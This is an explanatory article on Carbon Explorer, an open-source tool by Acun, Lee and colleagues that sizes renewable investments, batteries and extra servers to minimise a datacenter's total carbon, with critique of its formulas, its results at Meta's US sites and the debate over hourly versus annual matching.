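# Carbon Explorer: how Benjamin C. Lee and colleagues design datacenters around renewables and batteries

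## Why buying enough renewable energy each year left an hourly gap

Carbon Explorer is an open-source computer model for designing datacenters, the warehouse-sized buildings of servers that run internet services and train AI systems. It takes a datacenter's hourly power use and the hourly output of wind and solar farms in its region, and searches for the combination of wind and solar investment, batteries and extra servers with the lowest total carbon emissions. Eight researchers at Meta, the University of Pennsylvania, Harvard and Stanford built it. The paper describing it, *Carbon Explorer* by Bilge Acun, Benjamin C. Lee and colleagues (2023), appeared at ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture, programming languages and operating systems.

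By 2021 Google and Meta were each buying as much renewable electricity in a year as they used, but their datacenters still ran on gas and coal for many hours of the year. This gap motivated the work on Carbon Explorer. Datacenters worldwide used about 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, more than Ireland or Denmark uses in a year, and Acun and colleagues put the combined renewable investments of Amazon, Meta and Google at 22 gigawatts (GW).

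### How a company buys a year's worth of clean power

A datacenter usually draws its electricity from the same grid as nearby homes, and nobody can trace that power to a particular plant. A company that wants to say it runs on wind and solar power therefore relies on contracts and certificates.

The main contract is the power purchase agreement, a long-term deal to buy the output of a particular wind or solar farm. *Green Power Supply Options*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes two forms, both of which usually run for 10 to 20 years. In a physical agreement, the buyer takes the electricity itself, and buyer and farm must be in the same power market. In a financial agreement, the buyer receives no electricity. The farm sells its output at the wholesale price, and one party pays the other the difference between that price and a price they fixed in advance.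 If they fixed $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the market pays $20, the buyer owes the farm $10 for each MWh; if the market pays $40, the farm owes the buyer $10. The farm's owner therefore knows what price it will receive, and the buyer can be in another part of the country. Meta (2024) calls itself an "offtaker", meaning that developers build and operate the projects and Meta buys what they generate.

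Along with the power or the payments, the buyer normally receives one renewable energy credit for each MWh that the farm delivers to the grid. In the United States, these credits are the accepted legal basis for claiming to have used renewable electricity, as the EPA's *Renewable Energy Certificates (RECs)* explains. At the end of the year, the company compares its credits with the consumption on its electricity bills. If the credits equal or exceed the consumption, the company has achieved annual matching, which Acun and colleagues call Net Zero.

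In 2017, Google first bought enough renewable energy to match its annual use. Facebook (now Meta) followed in April 2021, when Urvi Parekh (2021) announced in *Achieving our goal* that 100 percent renewable energy supported its global operations. The company had contracts for more than 6 GW across 63 new wind and solar plants, all on the same grids as its datacenters. The financial agreements don't require a shared grid, so a buyer in Virginia could hold credits from a wind farm in Texas. But even plants on the same grid may not generate enough power in every hour to meet the datacenters' demand.

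### What the annual total hides

Suppose a datacenter draws a steady 20 megawatts (MW), or 480 MWh a day. Its owner buys the output of a solar farm that also produces 480 MWh a day, at a constant 48 MW over ten hours of daylight. (Real solar output varies, but a constant rate simplifies the arithmetic.) During those ten hours the datacenter uses 200 MWh, and the farm's other 280 MWh go to other customers. For the remaining fourteen hours the farm produces nothing, and the datacenter takes 280 MWh from whatever power stations are running. The owner's credits match 100% of the datacenter's consumption, but the farm met only 200 of the 480 MWh, or 42%, in the hours when the datacenter used them.

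A datacenter's power demand is nearly steady. Acun and colleagues found that processor use at an average Meta datacenter swings by about 20% over the day, but power demand varies by only about 4%. Nearly all of the hourly mismatch between renewable supply and demand therefore comes from the weather and the cycle of day and night.

Google's *24/7 by 2030* (2020) reported that in 2019, when the company bought enough renewable energy to match its annual electricity use, carbon-free sources on the same regional grids met only 61% of that use when counted hour by hour. The figure ranged from 3% in Singapore, where most power comes from natural gas, to 96% in windy Oklahoma. Without Google's purchases the global figure would have been 39%, so annual matching helped but left about two-fifths of the electricity without an hourly match. Google set a goal of 24/7 carbon-free operation by 2030, meaning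 carbon-free electricity for every hour of demand at every site.

In Carbon Explorer, Acun and colleagues give the comparable numbers for Meta in two regions, one where the local renewable supply is mainly wind and one where it is mainly solar. Meta's existing investments there helped it reach its annual target, but renewable coverage, the share of demand that renewable supply meets hour by hour, was only 46% and 51%.

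The two companies can't be ranked by these percentages, because they measure different things. Google counts all the carbon-free power on the local grid, including hydroelectric and nuclear plants that it did not pay for. Acun and colleagues count only wind and solar power in proportion to Meta's investment, and they estimate its timing from the regional grid's hourly records, not from meters at Meta's own farms. A Meta datacenter could have 46% coverage and still draw much hydroelectric power in the other hours. In both analyses, annual totals overstate hourly coverage by roughly similar amounts. Whether closing the gap at one company's sites also lowers emissions across the whole grid is a separate question.

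### Too much power at noon

Surplus hours are also a problem, because supply and demand on a grid must balance at every moment. When wind and solar farms produce more than the grid can use, they have to reduce their output, which grid operators call curtailment. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *Solar and wind power curtailments are rising in California* (2023), gives two causes: oversupply, when generation exceeds demand, and congestion, when power lines cannot carry the energy to where it is needed. Most curtailment happens in spring, when the sun is strong and few people need heating or air conditioning.

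Acun and colleagues state that curtailment in California reached 6% of renewable generation in 2021, when renewables supplied about a third of the grid's electricity. That percentage looks too high for the full year. The EIA's figures imply that California's main grid operator curtailed about 1.5 million MWh in 2021, and Amelia Blanke (2022), in *2021 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance*, puts the grid's total load at about 211 million MWh. If renewables met a third of that load, the curtailed share was nearer 2%.

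But curtailment has risen, as Acun and colleagues feared. It reached 3.4 million MWh in 2024, according to the EIA's *Solar and wind power curtailments are increasing in California* (2025). S&P Global reported a record 1.45 million MWh in May 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2021.

For a datacenter operator, this weakens the case for signing more contracts of the same kind. Solar farms in one region all produce at about the same time, so each new one adds most of its power when extra power is least useful, and none at night. An operator could use some of the surplus by running more computation at midday. But the EIA attributed most of California's curtailment in 2022 to congestion, and extra demand relieves a congested line only if the datacenter is on the same side of the bottleneck as the solar farms.

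### The carbon cost of the remedies

An operator has roughly three ways to close the hourly gap. It can buy far more wind and solar power, so that even hours with little wind or sun yield enough. It can store surplus power in batteries. Or it can use carbon-aware scheduling, moving computation that can wait, such as training an AI model or processing a day's data, to hours when clean electricity is plentiful. This is a form of demand response, which means changing electricity use to suit grid conditions.

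Researchers had worked on each of these for about a decade. One line of academic work put solar panels at the datacenter and matched the servers' workload to the solar supply. Íñigo Goiri and colleagues built one such system, Parasol, in 2013. Acun and colleagues think on-site generation is sensible for small installations but a poor fit for the largest operators, whose sites draw 20 to 40 MW. Those operators can invest in wind and solar farms elsewhere on the grid that are larger than any datacenter's own land is likely to allow.

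Researchers studying storage had mostly looked at the batteries that datacenters already own. These keep the servers running during a power cut, for up to tens of minutes, until the diesel generators start. Several groups had shown how to use such batteries to reduce peaks in demand or smooth a variable solar supply. Powering a whole site through a windless night takes a much larger battery.

The best-known example of scheduling came from Google. In 2021, Ana Radovanovic and colleagues there described a system that schedules flexible jobs based partly on the carbon intensity of the grid's electricity, meaning the emissions per unit of power.

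Acun and colleagues thought this literature left out the carbon that the remedies themselves cause. They distinguish operational carbon from embodied carbon. Operational carbon is the emissions from generating the electricity a datacenter uses, about 820 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour from coal and about 490 from natural gas. Embodied carbon is the emissions from manufacturing equipment, such as servers, batteries, and wind and solar farms, spread over the life of that equipment. A company that counts only operational carbon will regard every extra battery as an improvement, because a battery can only reduce the hours its datacenter runs on gas and coal. But making a battery that fills a gap on only three days a year may cause more emissions than the battery prevents.

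Scheduling needs no new power plant or battery, but it can require more servers. A datacenter that holds back work at night and catches up at noon needs enough servers for the noon rush, and some of them will stand idle the rest of the time. Making those extra servers emits carbon, and that carbon is spread over few hours of useful work. Acun and colleagues say that no existing work, including the Google system, had considered this trade-off between spare server capacity and cleaner electricity.

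### The authors and their case for joint design

Acun, then at Meta, was the first author of the Carbon Explorer paper, and Carole-Jean Wu, also at Meta, was the last. Kiwan Maeng and Manoj Chakkaravarthy worked at Meta too. Udit Gupta and David Brooks listed both Harvard and Meta as affiliations, and Fiodar Kazhamiaka listed Stanford.

Lee, the second author, is a computer architect, someone who designs processors, memories and the systems built from them. According to Lee's curriculum vitae, Lee earned a doctorate from Harvard in 2008, spent ten years at Duke University and has been a professor at the University of Pennsylvania since 2020. Lee was a visiting researcher at Meta's Fundamental AI Research group from 2021 to 2023, when this work was done, and has held a similar post at Google since 2024. Much of Lee's earlier research concerned power efficiency and the use of markets and game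 theory to divide a datacenter's resources among its users.

All eight authors had ties to Meta, whose datacenters they studied, including Kazhamiaka, who listed Meta as well as Stanford on a related paper the team published in 2022. These ties gave them hourly power records from working datacenters, which outsiders rarely see. But the main evidence about Meta's hourly gap therefore comes from people Meta employed or hosted, although the result is not favorable to the company.

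An early version of Carbon Explorer was already circulating in July 2022, when most of the same team explained the reasoning behind it in a short paper for HotCarbon, a workshop on sustainable computing. *Carbon Dependencies in Datacenter Design and Management* by Acun, Lee and colleagues (2022) argues that operators should decide together where to build, what energy to buy, how much storage to install and how to schedule the work. Operators and their researchers tend to treat these decisions one at a time.

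The argument is that each choice changes the value of the others. Choosing a site ties the operator to a regional grid for years, perhaps decades, and the region's pattern of wind and sun determines how long the gaps last and therefore how large a battery would have to be. Batteries and delayed jobs can partly substitute for each other, so a datacenter that can delay more work needs a smaller battery. In sunny hours, the operator also has to decide whether to use surplus power to run delayed jobs or to charge the batteries for the night. An engineer who sized the battery without knowing the job schedule would probably make it too large or too small.

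Scheduling also conflicts with how large operators save money. Power equipment is expensive, so they try to keep all of it in use by running batch jobs on underused servers and installing more servers than the site could power at once. A datacenter with 30 MW of capacity then uses about 30 MW day and night. To match demand to solar power, its operators would have to bring back the daily peaks and troughs they had worked to remove. They also can't move every delayable job to another site. Training an AI model can wait, but it may need particular hardware and data, and duplicating both at more sites would add carbon emissions.

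The workshop paper's authors doubt that better accounting would be enough. Hourly credits, which the industry was then developing, would show which hours a company's purchases had covered. But a company with enough credits for a given hour would have no reason to postpone any more work in that hour, even if the surrounding grid were short of clean power and burning gas. Datacenters, they argue, get the benefits of the credits while the grid bears the risk of balancing supply and demand. They would like electricity prices to vary more with the time of day, so that the largest customers have a reason to help.

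This argument is about structure and includes very little measurement. It makes a good case that the four decisions depend on one another, but it does not show how much carbon an operator would save by making them jointly, and the savings might differ a great deal between a windy site and a sunny one. The work was also a research proposal, not company policy. A footnote on the first page attributes the opinions to Meta's research organization and adds that the work "does not intend to reflect any of Meta's datacenter plans".

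## How Carbon Explorer compares renewables, batteries and extra servers

For each design, Carbon Explorer simulates a year of a datacenter's operation hour by hour. It compares the power the datacenter needs each hour with the power the chosen wind and solar farms would have supplied. A battery or a job scheduler reduces any shortfall as much as it can, and the grid supplies the rest. The program then adds the emissions from that grid power to those from making the equipment.

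### Hourly demand and supply

Meta supplied the hourly power use of each of its US sites. Acun and colleagues got 2020 wind and solar generation data for the surrounding grids from the EIA's Hourly Grid Monitor, which collects figures from balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal in each part of the US grid.

Carbon Explorer scales down a region's total wind output to represent the farms that one company pays for. It treats the year's highest wind output as the region's full capacity and scales every hour in proportion. If a region's wind output peaked at 4,000 MW and was 1,000 MW one afternoon in March, a 100 MW investment would count as producing 25 MW that afternoon. It scales solar output the same way.

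This keeps the real weather in the data, including the bad days. When Acun and colleagues instead assumed the same average output every day for a site in Oregon, full coverage seemed to need about a tenth of the investment.

But the scaling introduces its own biases. The farms in a region rarely all reach full output at once, so the yearly peak is usually lower than the capacity that developers built. If they had built 5,000 MW in the example, a 100 MW share would have produced 20 MW that afternoon, not 25. A region's combined output is also steadier than one farm's. Both effects make the investment look better than it would be. Curtailment makes it look worse, because the records include only the power the farms delivered, not what they could have delivered.

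### What coverage measures

Acun and colleagues define renewable coverage with this formula, where P_DC is the datacenter's power in a given hour and P_Ren is the renewable supply:

coverage = (1 − Σ(P_DC − P_Ren) / Σ P_DC) × 100

Lee and colleagues describe the result as the percentage of hours in which renewable power covers the datacenter's demand, but the formula adds up energy, not hours. They also leave out a necessary condition, that the first sum include only the hours when supply falls short. Without it, a surplus at noon cancels a shortfall at midnight, and the formula measures annual matching again.

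A made-up day of four hours, repeating forever, shows the difference. The datacenter draws a steady 20 MW.

| Hour | Demand (MW) | Renewables (MW) | Surplus (MWh) | Shortfall (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Renewables supply 90 MWh over the day and the datacenter uses 80 MWh, so the owner has more than matched its consumption. But the shortfalls add up to 30 MWh, so coverage is 1 − 30/80, or 62.5%. Counting only the hours when renewables fully meet demand would give 50%, or two hours out of four. Applying the formula literally would include the surpluses and give 112.5%.

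Acun and colleagues must in practice have left the surpluses out of their coverage calculation, because they report coverage of about half in two regions even though Meta's purchases already matched its annual use.

### Adding a battery

The simulated battery charges when renewable supply exceeds the datacenter's demand and discharges when supply falls short. In the four-hour day, a battery that loses no energy needs 30 MWh of capacity to raise coverage to 100%, enough to run a 20 MW site for 1.5 hours. It fills in the first hour, then delivers 10 MWh in the third and 20 MWh in the fourth.

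Real batteries lose some energy and can't always charge at full speed. Carbon Explorer represents this with a model called C/L/C, which Kazhamiaka, Rosenberg and Keshav (2019) introduced in *Tractable lithium-ion storage models for optimizing energy systems*. The letters describe how the model simplifies three properties of a battery:

- Voltage is constant (C), with one value for charging and another for discharging.
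- The limits on how full or empty the battery can get are linear (L): they change in proportion to the current.
- Efficiency is constant (C), so the battery loses a fixed share of the energy that passes through it.

The program also caps charging and discharging power. In each time step, it updates the energy stored in the battery by adding what goes in (minus losses) or subtracting what comes out (plus losses), then checks the limits.

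The linear limit matters most when a battery is nearly full. Kilian, Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Choosing the Right Battery Model for Data Center Simulations*, fitted C/L/C to a common lithium-ion cell that holds about 19 watt-hours. By their equation, the cell can charge at its maximum rate only until it holds about 14.5 watt-hours, then must charge more slowly. Their efficiency figures imply that about 96% of the energy put into the cell comes out again.

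For Carbon Explorer, Acun and colleagues fitted the model to lithium iron phosphate cells, which are common in large stationary batteries, and assumed that a battery can fill or empty in one hour. Users can also set the depth of discharge, the share of its capacity that a battery uses before recharging. Shallower discharges make a battery last longer but require a bigger one. At 80% depth, the 30 MWh in the example requires a 37.5 MWh battery.

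Kilian and colleagues object that the Carbon Explorer paper neither explains its choice of C/L/C nor considers more sophisticated models. They compared four battery models by simulating a 256-cell pack connected to two small servers and a solar panel over two June days in Berlin. The simplest model had no losses or power limits. The two most detailed models simulated the chemistry inside the cells, and one also included losses in the pack's wiring.

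With the most detailed model, the system drew a net 1,103 watt-hours from the grid, 8.5% more than with C/L/C and 41.5% more than with the lossless model. C/L/C also tracked the battery's charge level closely. It took about 0.2 milliseconds per time step, while the most detailed model took 95. For a single design over the 8,784 hours of 2020, C/L/C would take less than two seconds and the most detailed model about 14 minutes.

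The choice of C/L/C looks reasonable, though Carbon Explorer doesn't defend it. Fiodar Kazhamiaka, who helped develop the model, is also an author of Carbon Explorer, and the 2019 paper recommends C/L/C for large optimization problems. The 2019 paper also says that lithium iron phosphate cells hold a nearly constant voltage, which suits the model's first simplification.

But Kazhamiaka and colleagues also found a case where C/L/C did badly. They calculated how large a battery had to be to smooth a solar farm's output within each hour, with at most 10% of the energy needed from the battery going undelivered. The size calculated with C/L/C was more than twice that calculated with the more accurate models. Carbon Explorer's batteries instead store energy for later hours and overnight, so the error may not apply to them. Neither study tested the model on a large datacenter for a full year, and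 neither included aging.

Acun and colleagues made the battery model a separate module, so users can replace C/L/C and rerun the analysis with another model. They can also add other battery technologies, such as sodium-ion. The published results still depend on C/L/C.

### Moving work to sunnier or windier hours

The user sets two limits for the scheduler. The site's maximum capacity determines how much work can run at once, and the flexible share is the part of each hour's work that can wait. Within each day, the scheduler moves flexible work from the hours when electricity is most carbon-intensive to the hours when it is least carbon-intensive. It stops when it has moved all the flexible work or when the servers are full. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best move available at each step and never revises an earlier one.

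Suppose 40% of the work in the four-hour day is flexible. The scheduler moves 8 MWh out of each of the two short hours, reducing demand in each to 12 MW. The third hour is then short by 2 MWh and the fourth by 12, and coverage rises from 62.5% to 82.5%. The 16 MWh of postponed work has to run in the two hours of surplus. Divided evenly, it raises demand there from 20 to 28 MW, so the site needs 40% more server capacity. More servers would not raise coverage further, because the remaining work can't be postponed.

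Acun and colleagues say the scheduler should minimize the day's sum of P_DC − P_Ren. Like the coverage formula, this sum needs to leave out the hours when renewable supply exceeds demand. Otherwise, moving work within a day would not change the sum, because total demand stays the same.

Niewenhuis, Talluri and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenDC-STEAM* that Carbon Explorer shifts the datacenter's total power and does not model individual machines or tasks. It therefore can't show whether postponed jobs would pile up and miss their deadlines. Its scheduler is also given the whole day's weather in advance, while a working scheduler would have to rely on forecasts. For both reasons, its estimated savings are closer to an upper bound than to a prediction.

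The simplification does keep the problem small. Acun and colleagues warned in their workshop paper that a scheduler optimizing every server or job separately might have too many variables to be practical.

### Using the battery first

When a design has both a battery and a scheduler, Acun and colleagues chose to drain the battery first and postpone work only when the battery reaches its maximum depth of discharge. When surplus power returns, waiting jobs run first and the battery charges with what is left. They chose this order to keep delays short.

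In the four-hour day, a 22 MWh battery supplies the missing 10 MWh in the third hour and has 12 MWh left. In the fourth hour it supplies those 12 MWh, and the scheduler postpones the remaining 8 MWh of work, the full 40% that can wait. The postponed work runs in the first two hours of the next day alongside the usual load, and there is still enough surplus to refill the battery, so coverage is 100%.

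Scheduling reduces the battery capacity the site needs by 8 MWh, but the site then needs at least 20% more server capacity to run the delayed work. Whether this reduces total emissions depends on how much carbon is emitted in making the batteries and servers.

### The carbon in the equipment

Acun and colleagues use these figures for embodied carbon:

| Equipment | Embodied carbon | Expected life |
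|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 10–15 g CO2 per kWh generated | 20 years |
| Solar farm | 40–70 g CO2 per kWh generated | 25–30 years |
| Lithium-ion battery | 74–134 kg CO2 per kWh of capacity | 3,000 full cycles, or 4,500 at 80% depth |
| Server | 744.5 kg CO2, times 1.16 for buildings | 5 years |

The battery range depends mostly on how much renewable energy the factory uses. Materials account for 59 kg and recycling for 15 kg, while assembly adds 0 to 60 kg.

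The server figure comes from one Hewlett Packard Enterprise model with a single processor and 48 gigabytes of memory, a much simpler machine than the servers that train AI models. The multiplier of 1.16 comes from Meta's 2019 accounts, in which emissions from construction were about a sixth of those from computing hardware. Acun and colleagues caution that those accounts record a building's construction emissions in the year it is built rather than spreading them over its life.

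To calculate operational carbon, Carbon Explorer assigns each source on the grid a fixed emissions figure per kWh, such as 490 grams for natural gas, 650 for oil, 24 for hydroelectric power and 12 for nuclear.

The figures for wind and solar are per kWh generated, but a datacenter may use only a fraction of what its farms generate. If it uses only one in ten kWh from an additional solar farm and gets no credit for the rest, each kWh it uses carries 400 to 700 grams of embodied carbon, about as much carbon as a kWh from gas. This is why the carbon-optimal design can have less than 100% coverage.

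### When storage and extra servers repay their carbon

The same inputs allow two break-even calculations. These are calculations from the paper's inputs, not results that Acun and colleagues report.

Manufacturing a battery has a carbon footprint of 74 to 134 kg per kWh of capacity. Over 3,000 full cycles, each kWh of capacity delivers 3,000 kWh, so the footprint is about 25 to 45 grams per kWh delivered. If each cycle uses only 80% of the capacity, the battery lasts 4,500 cycles and delivers 3,600 kWh per kWh of capacity, which lowers the footprint to about 21 to 37 grams. Even after adding the carbon of the solar farm that charged the battery, the total is far below the 490 grams per kWh from gas.

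An extra server has an embodied carbon footprint of 744.5 × 1.16, or about 864 kg, which is 173 kg for each of its five years. Gas power emits 490 grams per kWh, so the server offsets its footprint if it moves about 350 kWh a year off gas. At a power draw of 200 watts, that would take almost five hours of postponed work every day of the year. Any power the server used while idle would raise the requirement.

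A heavily used battery could deliver the same 350 kWh with 9 to 16 kg of embodied carbon, less than a tenth of the server's 173 kg. So the battery-first rule, which Acun and colleagues chose to limit delays, usually makes sense for carbon too.

The storage figure assumes that the battery completes all 3,000 cycles before it wears out from age, and many batteries would not. Irion, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Microgrid Composition for Sustainable Data Centers*, used C/L/C to simulate a small datacenter with its own wind turbines, solar panels and battery in Houston and in Berkeley, California. In the designs they highlight, the battery went through only 41 to 206 cycles in the year. At 100 cycles a year, a battery would take 30 years to complete 3,000, but Irion and colleagues expect batteries to need replacing after 10 to 15 years.

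A battery could cycle less often and still save carbon compared with gas power. By Carbon Explorer's inputs, a battery offsets the emissions from its manufacture after about 150 to 270 full cycles, and even 41 cycles a year for ten years would exceed that. But these figures are averages over the whole battery, and the last few MWh of capacity may cycle too rarely to offset the emissions from making them.

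Newer estimates of emissions from battery manufacturing also differ. Irion and colleagues used 62 kg per kWh for lithium iron phosphate, which is below Carbon Explorer's range. Niewenhuis and colleagues assumed 100 kg per kWh and a ten-year battery life, and cited a range of 30 to 500 kg per kWh.

The power a battery replaces matters at least as much. Niewenhuis and colleagues simulated three computing workloads in 158 grid regions, and batteries raised total carbon in about a third of the regions for each workload. Their batteries charged from the grid in its cleaner hours, so they saved only the difference in carbon between cleaner and dirtier grid power. Where that difference was small, the savings did not offset the carbon emitted in making the battery. Carbon Explorer's batteries charge only from surplus wind and solar power, so they save more carbon, but the savings shrink if the grid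 would otherwise have supplied hydroelectric or nuclear power.

### Searching for the lowest total

The user sets ranges for wind, solar, battery capacity and extra servers. Carbon Explorer steps through those ranges, simulates every combination, adds up the operational and embodied carbon for each, and reports the lowest total. This exhaustive search finds the best design among those it simulates, but it could miss a better one that lies between two steps or outside the ranges.

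Testing ten levels of each of the four investments means simulating 10,000 designs, or about 88 million hours for one site. That is a practical reason to use a fast battery model and a simple scheduler. When Irion and colleagues ran an exhaustive search with more detailed simulations, 1,089 designs took more than 24 hours on parallel computers. A guided search, which used earlier results to decide what to try next, found about 80% of the best trade-offs between operational and embodied carbon in 350 trials.

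The code is in Facebook Research's *CarbonExplorer* repository on GitHub, mainly in two notebooks, which combine code with explanations. Its CC-BY-NC license lets people reuse and adapt the code for noncommercial purposes if they give credit. Researchers can therefore change any of the inputs above and rerun the search, but another company would probably need Meta's permission to plan its own datacenters with the code.

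## What it found at Meta's thirteen US sites

Acun and colleagues ran Carbon Explorer on Meta's thirteen US sites and concluded that running on carbon-free electricity in every hour does not always give a datacenter the lowest total carbon. With wind and solar farms alone, the carbon-optimal design left some demand uncovered by carbon-free electricity at every site. With batteries and scheduling as well, 100% coverage was carbon-optimal at five sites, and the optimal coverage was above 99% at all the others except Oregon.

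The thirteen sites are on ten regional grids, because Tennessee and Alabama share one and Illinois, Virginia and Ohio share another. The study therefore uses ten separate weather records. Renewable power comes mainly from wind on three grids, mainly from solar on three, and from a mix on four.

| Strategy | Coverage in the carbon-optimal design | Extra equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar only | 37–97% | None |
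| With batteries | 100% at four sites, 82–99% at the rest | 200–1,800 MWh of storage |
| With scheduling | 1–22 points more than wind and solar only | 6–76% more servers |
| With both | 100% at five sites, above 99% at the rest except Oregon | Extra servers, but a smaller battery than with batteries alone |

### How much each remedy added

Without batteries or scheduling, the sites with both wind and solar power did best, at 88–97%, because the two sources often fill each other's gaps. A site that relies on solar can't get much beyond 50%, no matter how many solar farms its owner pays for.

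Each extra farm also adds less coverage than the one before. In Oregon, raising coverage from 95% to 99.9% took more than five times the investment in farms needed to get from zero to 95%. The paper's introduction applies this ratio to datacenters in general, but Acun and colleagues calculated it for Oregon, where the wind is unusually erratic. They found that returns diminished less severely on grids with both wind and solar.

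Adding batteries made 100% coverage carbon-optimal in Tennessee, Alabama, Texas and New Mexico. The best designs used very large batteries, up to 1,800 MWh for a single datacenter. The biggest grid storage project Acun and colleagues knew of at the time held 1,200 MWh.

Tennessee and Alabama are on that list even though both rely on solar power and did badly without storage. The break-even figures for batteries may help explain why. A solar site uses its battery every night, so the battery soon offsets the carbon from its manufacture, whereas a battery that covers long lulls in the wind may sit full for weeks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Georgia and North Carolina also rely on solar and their best designs stayed below 100%.

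Scheduling raised coverage less, by between 1 and 21 percentage points (22 in their introduction), when Acun and colleagues assumed that 40% of each site's work could wait up to a day. A scheduler that must finish the work within a day can do little on a day with almost no wind. Even if all the work could wait, a site would need between 19% and more than 100% extra servers to reach full coverage. Operators might avoid buying some of those machines by briefly running existing processors faster.

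The study also tested how deeply to drain the batteries, which in the best designs were often either completely full or completely empty. Limiting the depth of discharge to 80% meant the sites needed larger batteries, which raised the batteries' embodied carbon by 43%. But the batteries lasted longer, and total carbon fell by 5% on average.

Replacing the lost capacity would take only 25% more battery, so the search seems to have added usable storage as well, presumably because longer-lived batteries have a smaller carbon footprint per kWh stored. Limiting discharge further, to 60%, could in theory let a battery last 10,000 daily cycles, or 27 years, but Acun and colleagues expect other kinds of aging to end its life sooner. Across the sites, tuning the depth of discharge cut total carbon by 3–9%.

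### Utah, North Carolina and Oregon

Three sites show how much depends on the local weather.

In Utah, Meta had invested in 694 MW of solar and 239 MW of wind. The mix keeps gaps in supply short, and with those investments about five hours of storage would be enough for 100% coverage. Yet Utah is not among the four sites where 100% coverage was carbon-optimal with batteries. Acun and colleagues don't explain why, but a design with fewer farms and slightly lower coverage may have less total carbon than one with all 933 MW.

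North Carolina has only solar, so each day the battery has to power the datacenter from late afternoon until the sun is strong enough the next morning. That takes 14 hours of storage, or 280 MWh for a 20 MW site.

Oregon's supply is mostly wind, and it varies greatly from day to day. The ten best days of 2020 brought about 2.5 times the average renewable output, while the worst brought almost none. A battery sized for one calm night would run out if the calm lasted several days, and work postponed from one calm day might fall on another. Farms and batteries could cut the site's operational carbon from 600 to 400 kilotons with little embodied carbon, but removing the remaining 400 would take far more equipment. Meta's investment there was 100 MW of solar, although wind is the region's stronger resource.

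### Where the paper's summaries disagree

Acun and colleagues give two very different figures for how much a site's total carbon can be cut. In one passage, adding batteries to wind and solar cuts it "by an order of magnitude", or about 90%. In another, adding both batteries and scheduling cuts it by 15–65%. Both figures can't be right if the starting point is the same, because a search that can use batteries and scheduling can also choose batteries alone. Its best result should be at least as good as the battery-only result.

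The paper's inputs support the smaller range. A solar site with 50% coverage that gets the rest of its power from gas has a carbon footprint of about 265–280 grams per kWh, nearly all of it from the gas. If a battery raises coverage to 100% and no solar power is wasted, the solar panels account for 40–70 grams and the battery for about 10–22. The total is then 50–92 grams, a cut of roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. The saving would usually be smaller, because a real design would waste some power and a grid with nuclear or hydroelectric plants would start from a lower figure. The first passage may refer to *operational* carbon, where a tenfold cut is easy to believe.

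The lists of best sites also differ. The introduction names Iowa, Nebraska and mixed regions such as Texas, while the results section names Nebraska, Utah and Texas. Nebraska and Texas are the safer choices because they appear in both. The results section ranks sites on wind and solar without storage, and batteries help the solar sites most, so neither list is a good reason for an operator planning a large battery to rule out Tennessee.

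### What the study leaves out

All the wind and solar data come from 2020, so a battery that just covers that year's worst week might fall short in another year. NYU Tandon's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching* describes a July 2026 study in which Michael Giovanniello and Dharik Mallapragada modeled a hydrogen plant on the Texas grid under nine years of weather. Plans based on a single year often left the plant short of clean power in other years. Matching every hour cost $0.68 to $1.18 more per kilogram of hydrogen than annual matching, depending on the year, and $1.29 more under a plan that held up across the years. These figures don't apply directly to datacenters, because a hydrogen plant can vary its output and store its product more easily, but Carbon Explorer probably also underestimates the storage a site needs to cope with every year.

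The scheduler knows each day's weather in advance, and Acun and colleagues leave the forecasting that a real one would need to future systems.

Carbon Explorer also minimizes carbon without accounting for cost. Acun and colleagues say that batteries, at $350 per kWh, would be a small part of the cost of a datacenter worth billions of dollars. At that price, 200 MWh costs $70 million and 1,800 MWh costs $630 million. The larger sum is almost a third of the cost of a two-billion-dollar datacenter, and it excludes the extra servers, wind farms and solar farms. A company might well cut emissions more by spending the money elsewhere.

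The model counts only carbon and leaves out the damage from lithium mining, the toxic waste from spent batteries, discarded servers and the water that cools datacenters. Acun and colleagues acknowledge these omissions. A design with 76% more servers would add to several of these harms even if its total carbon were lower.

### Whether hourly matching lowers emissions across the grid

Carbon Explorer calculates the carbon footprint of one datacenter at a time. In their 2022 workshop paper, Acun and colleagues warned that a datacenter's best choice may differ, "perhaps significantly", from the best choice for the grid. For example, a company can control when a battery charges if it's on the company's own site, but the same battery near the wind and solar farms could relieve crowded power lines and help balance supply for everyone.

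*Certificates without Electrons* (2026) explains the arithmetic behind the wider dispute. If a company buys as much clean energy in a year as it uses, its shortfalls in some hours must add up to the same amount as its surpluses in others. In the earlier example of the 20 MW datacenter with a solar farm, both were 280 MWh a day. If the surplus displaced as much gas and coal power as the datacenter used at night, annual matching would help the climate as much as hourly matching.

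Paying for a solar farm may not lower emissions. At noon on a grid with plenty of solar, the extra power may only displace other solar power, and someone may have built the farm anyway. Princeton Engineering summarizes a study of US power systems in which hourly matching was the only purchasing strategy that consistently lowered system-wide emissions. Annual matching did almost nothing to reduce them in the long term.

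That result depends on a restriction in the Princeton model, which let companies buy only from newly built plants in their own region, as WattTime's *Scientific Accuracy Complaint Against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Proposed Scope 2 Update* (2026) points out. WattTime is a nonprofit that favors a rival way of accounting for emissions.

Its own modeling suggests that hourly matching does little without this condition, known as additionality. Steinsultz (2025), in *Hourly matching without additionality has little to no impact on emissions reductions*, simulated Europe's grid in 2030, with buyers representing a quarter of commercial and industrial demand. When they could use certificates from existing plants, matching up to 90% of their hourly demand did not reduce emissions. Matching 100% saved 4 million tonnes, compared with the 62 million their demand caused. Europe already had so much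 clean power that the buyers could mostly claim existing supply.

A new-build rule helped, but the effect depended on whether buyers could also count clean power already on the grid. Suppose a company's contracts cover 75% of its demand in an hour when half the grid's power is clean. For the same electricity, it reports 87.5% if it applies the grid's share only to the uncovered quarter, or 125% if it applies that share to its whole demand. With either method, Steinsultz found little or no reduction in emissions until the match reached 100%. When buyers could not count grid power at all, emissions fell more at every level of matching, but full matching cost over €120 billion.

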